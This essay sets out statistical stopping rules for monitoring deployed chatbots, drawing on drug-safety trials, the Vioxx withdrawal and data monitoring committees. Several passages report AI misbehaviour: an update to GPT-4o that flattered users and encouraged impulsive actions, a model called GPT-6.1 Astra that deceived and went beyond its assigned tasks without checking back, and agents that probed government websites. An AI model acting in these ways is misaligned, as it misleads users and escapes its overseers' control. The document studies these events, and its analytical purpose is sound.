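The costs are harder to agree on. *C* includes the extra injuries that a bad version would cause, and *S* includes what users lose when a good version is withdrawn. Whether *S* should also include the developer's lost revenue is an ethical question.

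### The value of waiting

This rule treats the first look as the last chance to decide, but the team can wait for the second look, when it will know more. Suppose the developer plans to replace this version after 14 million conversations, so 12 million remain at the first look. At the feared rate, those would bring 24 extra incidents: 4 before the second look and 20 after it. Suppose also that losing an acceptable version does as much harm as 2 incidents for every million conversations it would have handled. Wrongly stopping and wrongly continuing then do equal harm at each look, and the simple rule gives a first boundary of 9.

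The next table compares the losses from three choices at the first look, measured in incidents. We assume that a team that waits will make the best decision at the second look.

| Incidents at the first look | Stop now | Never stop | Wait for the second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11.8 | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 16.2 | 6.5 |
| 11 | 4.6 | 19.4 | 6.1 |

Waiting is the best choice at 9 and 10 incidents, so the first boundary rises to 11. If the next look were 10 million conversations away instead of 2 million, waiting would expose more people, so the boundary would be 10.

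Plans with more looks use the same reasoning, which *Optimal sequential multiple hypothesis tests* (2008) sets out in general form. The calculation runs backward from the final look:

1. For every possible count at the final look, the team finds the cheaper of stopping and continuing.
2. At the look before, it calculates the average cost of waiting, given that it will make the best choice at the end.
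3. It compares this with the cost of deciding now and keeps the smaller figure.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it reaches the first look.

A computer can do this easily for two possible rates and a few looks. Ekström and Wang (2021) note in *Bayesian sequential composite hypothesis testing in discrete time* that exact formulas are rare when the rate could take many values. Their model also assigns a fixed cost to every observation. This suits a laboratory better than a product on sale, where an extra day of monitoring does no harm if the chatbot is acceptable but lets it injure people if it is not.

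### Bayesian monitoring of an unknown rate

The calculations above allow only two incident rates, 2 and 4 per million. The true rate could be 3, or 7. The usual *gamma–Poisson model* allows any rate. It describes the team's initial beliefs with a gamma distribution, whose two parameters, *a* and *b*, work like earlier data: *a* incidents in *b* million conversations. After *c* new incidents in *n* million conversations, the parameters become *a* + *c* and *b* + *n*, and the estimated rate is

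(*a* + *c*) / (*b* + *n*)

The team stops when the probability that the incident rate is unacceptably high passes a cutoff. According to *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials*, the cutoff in cancer trials is usually between 0.80 and 0.95. Researchers simulate the trial to find a cutoff that rarely stops an acceptable treatment and usually stops a dangerous one.

Suppose the chatbot team's initial beliefs carry the same weight as having seen 2 incidents in 1 million conversations. At the first look, the probability that the rate exceeds 2 per million passes 80% at 7 incidents, 90% at 8 and 95% at 9. Two of the three boundaries from the cost rule fall within this range of 7 to 9 incidents.

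Suppose the team uses 20 incidents in 10 million conversations. The average is still 2 per million, but the belief is ten times as strong, and the boundary for a 95% cutoff rises from 9 to 13. The chance of a stop at the feared rate falls from 41% to 6%. A developer could therefore make the test almost useless with an assumption that looks neutral. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek raise the same concern about drug companies that choose favorable assumptions. They ask researchers to state the initial distribution clearly and let reviewers see how much it affects the result.

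A Bayesian team does not have to adjust for repeated looks the way a group-sequential test does. If the initial beliefs are sound, a 95% probability means the same thing after one look or fifty. But more looks still give an acceptable chatbot more chances to cross the boundary. When continuing costs five times as much as a needless stop, the simple cost rule sets boundaries of 7 and 13 at the two looks. Together, these boundaries give a 14% false-alarm probability and 85% power, compared with 4.5% and 74% for the Pocock-type plan.

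Statisticians disagree about whether that 14% matters. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, cites the biostatistician Frank Harrell, who objects to tying Bayesian decisions to false-alarm limits because decision-makers need the probability that a treatment works. Martens and Lian's software instead sets the gamma–Poisson cutoff to give a chosen false-alarm probability. Publishing the false-alarm probability for a product on sale seems sensible even if the costs determine the boundary, because outsiders may not share the developer's initial beliefs.

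Regulators are becoming more open to the Bayesian approach. A summary of the FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), says that the usual success criteria may not suit Bayesian analyses. The agency no longer insists on a false-alarm limit when researchers use substantial prior information, which Gelman and colleagues call a major break, though it still does when they use no prior information. The draft covers drugs and biological products, so it is only a precedent for AI.

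### Matching the action to the evidence

A developer can do several things short of withdrawing a product. In order of severity, it can:

1. freeze the release, so that current users keep the new version but nobody else gets it;
2. restrict a use or a group of users, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways but not from surface streets;
3. roll back to the previous version;
4. withdraw the product altogether.

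The cost rule applies to each action separately, with *S* as the cost of taking that action needlessly and *C* as the harm it would prevent. The ratios below are illustrative, with the same 10% starting probability at the first look.

| Action | *S*/*C* | Boundary | Chance of reaching it at the baseline rate | Chance at the feared rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1/8 | 6 | 21% | 81% |
| Restrict | 1/5 | 7 | 11% | 69% |
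| Roll back | 1 | 9 | 2.1% | 41% |
| Withdraw | 4 | 11 | 0.3% | 18% |

Freezing a release should have the lowest boundary because a mistaken freeze does little harm. Some people wait longer for the new version, and the team can resume the release once the evidence improves. A false alarm in one release out of five may therefore be reasonable for a freeze, though it would be intolerable for a withdrawal.

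Even an action that causes little disruption is worth taking only if it prevents some harm. A freeze doesn't protect people who already have the new version, so it is useless once everyone has it. A restriction helps only if the incidents are concentrated in the use or group that the developer restricts. Withdrawal makes sense mainly when the previous version is dangerous too. Otherwise, a rollback would prevent the extra incidents and leave people with a working product.

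Some medical trials already use a low threshold for a reversible step. *A safety study of intraoperative radiation therapy following stereotactic body radiation therapy*, a protocol for patients with pancreatic cancer, puts the expected rate of serious complications at about 25%. It suspends enrollment if there is at least a 70% probability that the true rate is above 40%. Serious complications in two of the first three patients are enough to trigger a suspension. If the true rate were 25%, this would happen 16% of the time, but it would only pause enrollment. The protocol also pauses enrollment after six patients so that the safety assessments can catch up.

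### When rollback is not available

A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can usually restore the previous version within minutes or hours. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone may have a copy. The developer can stop distributing the file, warn users and publish a corrected version, but it cannot make people delete the old one. It also may not know how many conversations take place, and so may have no measure of exposure to use in a stopping rule.

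The important decision therefore comes before release. Suppose that delaying an acceptable model for two days does as much harm as 4 incidents. A hosted chatbot with double the accepted rate causes 4 extra incidents before the first look, so under the cost rule the developer should hold it back if the probability of a doubled rate is above 50%. If people have 100 million conversations with copies of published weights, a doubled rate means 200 extra incidents, and the threshold for holding the weights back falls to 2%.

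Rollback can also be incomplete for a hosted system. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that modify themselves, notes that developers can often restore earlier code or prompts if they have kept each version in an isolated setting, but it treats saved data and real-world actions separately. Restoring last week's chatbot does not cancel a payment that this week's version made or remove a false statement from a customer's file. The survey recommends stronger outside evidence and explicit authorization before anyone relies on changes that are harder to reverse.

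The previous version may be unusable for other reasons. If the developer released the update to close a security hole, rolling back reopens it. *S* is then much larger, and restricting the affected use may be better.

### Is a corrected version a new system?

After a stop, the developer usually fixes the problem, wants to release the product again, and has to decide what to do with the old count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that road tests support a claim about a vehicle's reliability only if every test used the same software version. It considers data from earlier versions unlikely to be usable for machine-learning components, because engineers cannot explain those models well enough to know what a change has affected.

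By that standard, chatbots change very often. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, counts the weights, system prompt, filters, document retrieval and routing between models as part of the system. A change to any of them can make earlier evidence less relevant.

But if every update resets the count, frequent updates can keep each count too small to trigger a stop. Suppose the chatbot's developer releases a new version after every million conversations. At the accepted rate, each version has 2 expected incidents, and the lowest boundary that keeps the false-alarm probability under 5% is 6 incidents. A version with double the accepted rate has only a 21% chance of reaching that boundary.

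| After five versions, all with the same rate | A new count for each version, boundary 6 | One continuing count, boundary 16 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm at the baseline rate | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| Chance of detecting a doubled rate | 70% | 84% |

Resetting the count produces more false alarms and still misses more of the dangerous products. More frequent updates make detection harder. With a new version every 250,000 conversations, the boundary would be 3, and each version with a doubled rate would have an 8% chance of reaching it.

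A single continuing count has the opposite weakness, since records from old versions can hide a change. It also makes a restart difficult. Suppose the chatbot stopped with 9 incidents at the first look, and the developer then fixed the problem completely. If the corrected version inherits those 9 incidents and the second boundary of 14, it has a 37% chance of stopping again at the second look.

*Partial carry-over* gives earlier evidence less weight. In the gamma–Poisson model, the team can count each old incident and each old conversation as half. The next table shows three cases in which earlier versions had 4 million conversations and the new version has had 1 million. The percentages are the probabilities that the new version's rate is above 2 incidents per million conversations, with no other prior information. Percentages above a 95% cutoff are in bold.

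| Case | Full reset | Half weight | Continuing count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate has been high throughout (16 old incidents, 4 new) | 86% | **98%** | **99.7%** |
| The new version is worse (8 old, 6 new) | **98%** | 92% | 86% |
| The new version fixes the problem (16 old, 2 new) | 41% | 92% | **99%** |

Full reset misses the persistent problem. The continuing count misses the new problem and would stop a version that appears to be fixed. Half weight gives the right answer in the first and third cases but narrowly misses the second. A team could cover all three by keeping a count for each version and another for the whole product, and dividing the false-alarm probability between them. The product count would restart only after a fix that addressed the cause of the incidents, not after a routine update.

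### How much old evidence should count

Half is an arbitrary weight. Researchers on driverless cars have tried to derive the weight from the assessor's confidence that the change did no harm. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticize the habit of reusing either all of the old evidence or none of it. In their example, a car with unchanged software has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. Hazardous situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous.

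Using the least favorable assumptions consistent with those beliefs, they find that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 summer ones. With 200 successful summer scenarios, the first 1,000 winter scenarios raise the assessor's confidence from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds little. They leave software updates to future work.

The earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, which did consider updates, found that a very long safe record can eventually increase the test miles a new version needs. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. The least favorable explanation for the other 20% is that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is just below the required standard. The longer the old version drives without a death, the better the record fits that explanation, and the more testing the new version needs.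 This result is odd, but it arises because driving the old version, however far, cannot remove the doubt about the update.

These methods concern evidence of safety, but a developer restarting after a stop has evidence of danger. It should assign a higher starting probability to a raised incident rate than it would for a routine update, because its first diagnosis of the fault may be wrong. If the chatbot team gives a corrected version a 50% probability of still having a doubled rate, and the costs are equal, the boundary at the first look is 6 incidents, compared with 9 for the original release.

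The team can also require evidence that the incident rate is low enough before it restores the product to everyone. In Zhao's example, a customer-support chatbot must have a serious failure rate below 2.5%. Its estimated rate in tests is 1.8%, but the 95% upper limit is 2.9%, so it does not pass. In the worked example, the team could limit the corrected version to a small share of users until it is 95% confident that the rate is below 4 per million. After 4 million conversations, the version would pass if it had no more than 9 incidents. A version back at the baseline rate has a 72% chance of passing.

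*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for driverless cars called "confidence bootstrapping". The fleet starts with limited driving, and each period of safe operation supports a longer one.

A budget for total harm, like the one in Li and colleagues' release method, should not reset with each new version of the software, because a fix does not undo the injuries that earlier versions caused.

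## How commercial interest can delay a stop

The cost rule gives a sensible boundary only if the people applying it count everyone's costs. A developer that stops a product loses revenue at once, but most of the harm from continuing falls on other people. With equal costs overall, the chatbot's boundary at the first look was 9 incidents. If the developer expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm, the best boundary for the developer is 11. If lost revenue also doubles its cost of stopping, that boundary rises to 12, and the chance of stopping a chatbot with incidents at the feared rate is 11%, compared with 41% at a boundary of 9.

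A developer that has published a boundary of 9 cannot openly raise it to 12, but it can get much the same result by choosing how to count incidents. This can happen without anyone falsifying data or even intending to delay a stop, because people who would lose money by stopping tend to find the arguments against stopping more convincing.

### Six ways to postpone a crossing

The table shows how six such choices affect the plan with boundaries of 9 and 14 when the chatbot's true rate is the feared 4 incidents per million conversations.

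| Choice | Example | Chance of a stop at the first look | Chance of a stop by the second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The original plan | 41% | 74% |
| Narrow definition | A quarter of incidents no longer count | 15% | 35% |
| Favorable baseline | The accepted rate becomes 3 per million, so the boundaries rise to 12 and 19 | 11% | 28% |
| Padded exposure | One in four counted conversations is harmless extra use | 15% | 35% |
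| Late adjudication | A quarter of new cases are still under review at each look | 15% | 54% |
| Reset | A new version after the first look starts from zero, with a boundary of 9 | 41% | 65% |
| Reinterpretation | The team excludes up to two cases if the total reaches the boundary | 18% | 54% |

The narrow definition and the padded exposure each make a rate of 4 per million look like 3. Either can have an innocent explanation. A developer might leave out incidents in which the user deliberately tricked the chatbot, which is fair as long as the baseline leaves them out too. If the developer adds the chatbot to a search box, millions of people may ask it about opening hours, and the incident rate will fall even though nobody is safer.

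Reviewers may have good reason to take longer over a case, such as a missing medical record. But the developer decides how many reviewers to hire, so it also influences how long reviews take. Setting a deadline and counting every case still open at that point as an incident would remove the advantage of delay.

Reinterpretation is probably the hardest of the six for a team to recognize in its own work, because some counted cases will be mistakes and removing them is good practice. But if the team rereads its cases only when the total reaches the boundary, it finds incidents it wrongly included and never looks for those it wrongly left out.

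These choices also add up. Suppose the developer drops a quarter of incidents from the count and raises the baseline to 3 per million. A chatbot with twice the originally accepted rate then has only a 4.7% chance of being stopped, about the same as an acceptable chatbot had under the original plan. An outsider couldn't detect the change from the incident totals and boundaries alone. They would also need a dated record of the original definitions, which is one reason trials use written protocols and independent committees.

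### Rofecoxib, 1999–2004

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how a dispute over a baseline can delay a stop. Merck developed it to relieve arthritis with less damage to the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. US and European regulators approved it in 1999, and by 2003 it was bringing in about $2.5 billion a year.

Merck's VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. According to the review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, rofecoxib roughly halved the incidence of serious stomach and bowel damage. But Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) report in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* that 0.5% of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. The FDA received these results in June 2000.

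With about 4,000 patients in each group, those percentages mean about 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. If the drugs were equally risky, a split that unfavorable to rofecoxib would occur less than once in 1,000 trials, so chance was a poor explanation. The investigators suggested instead that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them.

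Naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks to account for the whole difference. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) later combined the observational studies of naproxen and estimated that it reduced heart attacks by about 14%. That would have lowered the rate from 0.5% to about 0.43%, still far above 0.1%.

Mukherjee (2001) used a different baseline, the placebo patients in earlier trials of heart-attack prevention. Their heart attack rate was 0.52% a year, compared with 0.74% for rofecoxib in VIGOR. The difference was statistically significant, but rheumatoid arthritis increases the risk of heart disease, so VIGOR's patients might have had more heart attacks than the placebo patients whichever drug they took. The paper called for further trials.

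In April 2002, rofecoxib's label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes, but the drug stayed on sale for more than two years. The trial that ended its sales, APPROVe, was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) reports that the trial randomly assigned 2,587 patients to the drug or a placebo, with treatment planned for three years. Cardiovascular risk was higher with rofecoxib after 18 months, and because the comparison was a placebo, a protective effect on the heart could not explain the difference this time. Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide in September 2004.

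By then, more than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib. The APPROVe trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) notes that this could mean 1.3 million extra events worldwide. That estimate is probably too high, because many people took the drug for much less time than the trial's patients. In the paper's UK records, more than a quarter of current users had been taking it for a month or less, and these users had no clear increase in risk.

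### How early the risk was detectable

In November 2004, Merck's chief executive told a US Senate committee that, until the APPROVe trial, the company's combined trials had shown no difference in "confirmed" heart events between rofecoxib and placebo, according to Medical Xpress (2009). Joseph Ross and colleagues tested this claim in 2009 by pooling 30 placebo-controlled Merck trials, with 20,152 patients, and working out what the same analysis would have found at earlier dates.

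| Data up to | Risk with rofecoxib, relative to placebo | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93–5.81 | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00–1.96 | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07–1.80 | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16–1.76 | below 0.001 |

These P values make no allowance for repeated checks. If Merck had planned five looks with Pocock's boundary, the June 2001 result would not have crossed it, although people often cite that date, more than three years before the withdrawal, as when the risk became detectable. The April 2002 result would have crossed the boundary for a one-sided 5% test and come close to the stricter one for a two-sided test. So even with a proper stopping rule, the placebo trials could have supported a stop almost two and a half years before the withdrawal.

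MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* quotes a Merck spokesman as saying that the study "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". The article also notes that all of the researchers had worked as consultants for people suing Merck.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an incident. Ross and colleagues counted every death from any cause and every clot-related event that a trial investigator reported, whereas Merck's claim was about confirmed heart events. Confirmation removes misdiagnoses, and it treats both groups alike if reviewers do not know which drug each patient took. But it leaves fewer events, so a real increase in risk is more likely to fall short of statistical significance.

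Outsiders could not have settled the matter at the time because six of the trials, covering 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe, were unpublished. MDedge reports that these trials became known only through the lawsuits.

Other researchers have looked for the risk in medical records. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used two designs on the records of British family doctors:

- They matched 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 users who had not. Current use of the drug carried an 18% higher risk than past use.
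- They also compared each affected patient's last three months with earlier periods in the same person's life. This *case-crossover* design removes fixed differences between people, such as their genes. It gave an 83% higher risk.

They then repeated both analyses with only the data from the first year on sale, the first two years and so on.

| Analysis | Data | Earliest signal | Time before withdrawal |
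|---|---|---|---|
| Patadia and colleagues | Health records from four European countries | Third quarter of 2000 | 4 years |
| Jüni and colleagues | Published and regulatory trial data on heart attacks | End of 2000 | 3 years 9 months |
| Moslemzadeh and colleagues, case-crossover | UK family doctors' records | May 2001 | 3 years 4 months |
| Ross and colleagues | Merck's placebo-controlled trials | June 2001, or April 2002 with a correction for repeated checks | 3 years 3 months, or 2 years 5 months |
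| Moslemzadeh and colleagues, matched controls | UK family doctors' records | May 2002 | 2 years 4 months |

The two UK signals were strong enough to remain significant after a correction for five looks. Bias is a greater concern. The case-crossover estimate after two years was 3.94, about double the final one, and rising prescriptions could have inflated it. When a drug is becoming more popular, patients are more likely to be taking it now than a year ago, whether or not it harms them. A Danish study that Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite used a control group to allow for this trend and still found the risk after only a year and a half.

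The results from Patadia and colleagues call for more caution. Their method does not correct for differences between people who did and did not take rofecoxib, and they estimate that delays in accessing records could have postponed the signal by six months to a year.

All of these researchers also knew which drug and which harm to examine. A monitoring system in 2000 would have had to test many drugs for many side effects, and some harmless drugs would have triggered alarms.

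Even so, the trials and the medical records have different weaknesses, and nearly all the signals fall between late 2000 and mid-2002. It is hard to say that Merck should have been certain by then, but it did not need certainty to take a smaller step, such as restricting the drug to patients at low risk of heart disease or running a placebo-controlled trial designed to measure the heart risk.

Voluntary reports from doctors and patients would not have helped. In the World Health Organization's database, Patadia and colleagues found that reports of heart attacks with rofecoxib crossed the usual threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal, although about 93% of the reported heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so few doctors suspected the drug until they heard about it in the news. A chatbot developer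 that waits for complaints could also be late to detect any harm that users do not connect to the chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release the update in unusual detail.

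The training had used a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the company had the following evidence:

- Its automated tests generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.
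- No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI released the update because of favorable user data, and later called this "the wrong call". Flattery is likely to make users rate a model more highly, so more data of the same kind would have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. The ratings were also closely tied to the company's commercial interest, since people use a product more if they like it. OpenAI presents the decision as a mistake in weighing evidence and does not mention commercial pressure. Either explanation is possible, and the company may not know how much each contributed.

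Once the problem was obvious, OpenAI acted quickly. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Most users had the update for three or four days.

OpenAI rolled back the update quickly in large part because anyone could see the flattery in an ordinary conversation and the previous version was available as a replacement. No preset boundary triggered the rollback, so a problem that affected 4 conversations in a million would probably have gone unnoticed. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behavior problems based on testers' impressions, even when the user data look good. That gives testers more influence, but the company still decides how bad an impression has to be to block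 a release.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies sometimes act against their commercial interest. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back models several times, at some cost to themselves.

On August 18, OpenAI said it had slowed its training of new models. Liu (刘, 2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI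 Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one of staying within its authority and the other of reporting its own actions. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, writes that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns.

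On November 30, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) says the main reasons for the delay were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

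| Decision | What prompted it, according to the company or press reports | Preset incident boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows training, August | One serious incident, and a model close to a preset capability threshold | No |
| OpenAI pauses training, September | Unexpected behavior by its agents | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in tests before release | No |
| Anthropic delays training and pauses releases, November | A precaution | No |

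None of the stated reasons was an incident count or rate that the company had set in advance. OpenAI's August decision came closest, since its framework already contained the cybersecurity threshold, but that threshold concerns what a model can do, not how often it has caused harm. On the same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. A company may have good reasons to revise a rule just as a model approaches the rule's limit, but outsiders then need to see both versions to know whether the limit has changed.

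The decisions were costly. Lotz quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

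A pause can also help a company commercially. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading cannot show that investors welcomed the delay, but they clearly did not punish it. OpenAI's August pause came as some of its investors were complaining about slow revenue growth. Liu describes online commenters who suspected that the pause was marketing or a cover for disappointing training runs. Outsiders can't easily confirm or rule out either suspicion.

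These cases are some evidence that developers will stop themselves, but the evidence is limited. All four decisions affected models that had not yet reached the general public, so the companies gave up future income but took nothing away from existing customers. The public also hears about the pauses that companies announce, but not about those that were proposed internally and rejected.

### When should the decision stay with the firm?

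Economists have studied a similar problem in drug approval. In *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), Henry and Ottaviani model an "informer" (the drug company), who pays for research, and an "evaluator" (the regulator), who decides whether to approve the product. The informer gains from approval even if the product is bad. It cannot fake results, but it can decide when to stop collecting them.

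Choosing when to stop testing gives a company considerable power over whether its product is approved. Suppose 70 out of 100 products are safe and the regulator approves any product that is at least 90% likely to be safe. If research is almost free, a company's best strategy is to keep testing until the probability reaches exactly 90% or falls to zero. About 78 products will reach 90%, because the 70 safe products are 90% of 78. The regulator therefore approves about 8 unsafe products on honest evidence, all of which it would have rejected if the companies had continued testing.

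A regulator could demand more evidence, but it does not pay for the research, so it may demand too much. Companies would then abandon some good products because testing them would cost more than they are worth. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, giving authority to the informer (here, the company) is best for the company and regulator combined.

For a deployed chatbot, that condition usually fails. The conversations happen anyway, and reviewing flagged cases is cheap compared with a clinical trial. The model therefore gives little reason to let a large developer decide when there is enough evidence. The case is stronger for a small developer whose incidents need expensive expert investigation.

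McClellan's *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (2022) studies a regulator that commits to an approval rule in advance, while the company pays for the testing and can quit at any time. A fixed approval threshold is best in standard stopping problems, but McClellan shows that in this setting the regulator should lower the threshold as testing continues. If the results have been poor, a lower threshold gives the company a reason to keep testing a product that may still be good.

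This lets the company decide when to give up, but not whether the product is good enough. It also does not justify relaxing a harm boundary for a product on sale. A developer that earns money from a chatbot already has a reason to keep it running, and a boundary that loosened after bad results would protect the worst products. The argument is stronger where regulators depend on voluntary testing, because a developer that expects punishment for whatever it finds may stop looking.

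Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani come closest to the problem of a product on sale in *Regulation with Experimentation* (2022). In their model, a company experiments before release, and everyone continues to learn from the product's use afterward. Enough bad news leads to withdrawal. They compare three systems:

- Under *liability*, the company decides when to release and withdraw the product, but pays for the harm it causes.
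- Under *withdrawal regulation*, the company can release the product without permission, but a regulator can remove it.
- Under *authorization*, the company needs approval before release.

Liability works well when the product brings few benefits to anyone but the company. The company then bears most of the costs and receives most of the gains, so the best decision for the company is close to the best decision for society. If the product greatly benefits other people, a company that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit will withdraw it too early, or never release it. For such products, in the model, it is better to shield the company from liability and rely on regulation.

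Chatbots probably bring large benefits to people other than their developers, so the model does not clearly support leaving the decision with the firm. Liability also changes a company's behavior only if victims can trace their injuries to the product and win in court, which is difficult when a chatbot is one of several influences on someone in distress. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but thinks safety also requires regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this view and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

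The rofecoxib case supports his doubts about relying on liability alone. In 2007, three years after withdrawing the drug, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US lawsuits. That was less than two years of the drug's sales at their 2003 level.

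## Who should see the data and who can order a stop

Drug companies also have a financial interest in how a trial turns out, so medical researchers have long asked outsiders to review the early results. In 1967, advisers to the US National Institutes of Health recommended a formal committee to do this, because they did not expect people closely involved in a trial to be fully objective about problems in its data.

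### How a data monitoring committee works

A *data monitoring committee* is a group of experts that reviews results during a trial and recommends whether to continue, change or stop it. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft meant to replace guidance from 2006, describes how such a committee should work. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a US public-private partnership, makes similar recommendations in *CTTI Recommendations: Data Monitoring Committees* (2025). US rules require a committee only for certain emergency trials that enroll patients without their consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one when participants are at risk of death or serious illness.

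The usual procedure has six steps:

1. The sponsor, meaning the company or institution responsible for the trial, appoints the members. They include doctors who specialize in the disease and a statistician who knows clinical trials. A high-risk trial may add an ethicist.
2. The sponsor checks for conflicts of interest. Members can accept a fee for their committee work but should have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. People with strong known views about the treatment are usually unsuitable.
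3. The committee and the sponsor agree on a charter before the first look, and ideally before the first patient enrolls. It sets out when the committee meets, which data it receives, who may attend and how it will use the stopping boundaries.
4. An independent statistician, who is not a member, analyzes the results by treatment group and presents them in a closed session. The sponsor's staff can attend only the open session, which covers matters such as recruitment and missing data.
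5. The committee makes a recommendation, and gives the sponsor only as much data as it needs to act on it. Most often, the recommendation is to continue as planned. The committee can also suggest a pause, a lower dose or the exclusion of patients at high risk.
6. The sponsor decides what to do.

The session is closed because a sponsor that knew which treatment was ahead might change the trial to suit the result. The FDA also advises committees not to judge individual cases, such as whether a patient had a heart attack, because they have seen the totals for each group. A separate panel that does not know who received which treatment should judge those cases.

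Committees usually need less proof of harm than of benefit to stop a trial, but they should still see how well the treatment works, because an effective drug may justify risks that a useless one would not.

CTTI also recommends that the committee be free to hold extra meetings and order extra analyses without telling the sponsor. It says a sponsor that rejects a recommendation should send its reasons and the committee's written advice to regulators and ethics boards, which can then act on their own judgment.

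### Where committees fall short

A committee will not always order an early stop. In late 1999, the committee for VIGOR, a trial comparing rofecoxib with naproxen, saw more heart problems and deaths in one group than in the other and let the trial continue.

Confidential interim results can also become public during a trial. In 2015, the drug company Orexigen published interim results, based on the first quarter of the planned events, from a heart-safety trial of its obesity drug. Patients taking the drug had 41% fewer heart attacks, strokes and heart-related deaths than those taking a placebo. By the halfway point, the difference had shrunk to 12% and was no longer statistically significant. The early release had compromised the trial, which ended early.

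Sponsors sometimes present results in a way the monitoring committee disputes. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a US trial. The trial's monitoring committee warned the company and US health officials that the figure might rely on outdated information. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the concern public the next day, and AstraZeneca soon issued a revised figure of 76%. The correction was quick because the committee could report directly to people outside the company.

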